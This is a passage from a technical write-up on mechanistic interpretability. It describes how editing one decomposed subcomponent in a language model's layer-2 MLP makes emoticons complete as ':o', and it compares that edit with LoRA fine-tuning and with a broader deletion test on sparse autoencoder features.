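If a subcomponent does one recognisable job, changing its weights should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as `:)` and `;)`. They wanted the model to finish every emoticon as a surprised face, `:o`, without affecting other uses of colons and semicolons.

In the MLP of layer 2, six subcomponents of the outgoing matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one of the six, 2.mlp.down:2359, kept its reading vector $v$ and replaced its writing vector $u$:

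$$W' = W - (u + \alpha\,\hat{o})\,v^\top$$

The unit vector $\hat{o}$ points in the direction that raises the score of the token "o". After the edit, the subcomponent adds $-\alpha\,\hat{o}$ times its reading. Its reading on emoticons is negative, so the minus sign makes the edit raise the score of "o" on them. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and a reading of −2, the subcomponent adds $6\hat{o}$.

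The edit required no training, and Goodfire says the edited model predicts surprised faces for all emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent was active, so the measurement leaves out any emoticons on which only the other five subcomponents were active.

They measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed on other tokens, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. They also fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons but a worse one across the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA's trade-off was better on both measures. LoRA also benefited from the decomposition, because they used the subcomponent's causal importance to find its training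 examples.

Editing a subcomponent can cause side effects even on inputs where the original was not causally important, because the edited weights act wherever the reading $v \cdot x$ is nonzero. A reading of 0.1 on an unrelated token may have been harmless before the edit, but it now adds $-0.3\hat{o}$. A good target for editing therefore needs both low activation and low causal importance outside its context, and this subcomponent has both. Layer 3 also processes the new signal before it reaches the output, which may cause further side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing a direction that disturbs that layer less.

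They chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to handle them exclusively, so they call the example cherry-picked. Cao and colleagues ran a broader test. They sampled features from a sparse autoencoder, deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on each feature, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all others. The table gives the result relative to deleting the same number of random components, where 1 means no better than random.

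| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's subcomponents did no better than random ones, and in Gemma-2-2B they did worse. These results come from the same single-matrix runs that did poorly on the odd-one-out test. The runs used settings far from the original ones, so they may understate what a well-tuned decomposition could do. They also tested deletion instead of rewriting. Still, the emoticon edit started from a subcomponent that already looked unusually specialised, so we can't infer from its success how precisely one could edit a behaviour chosen in advance.
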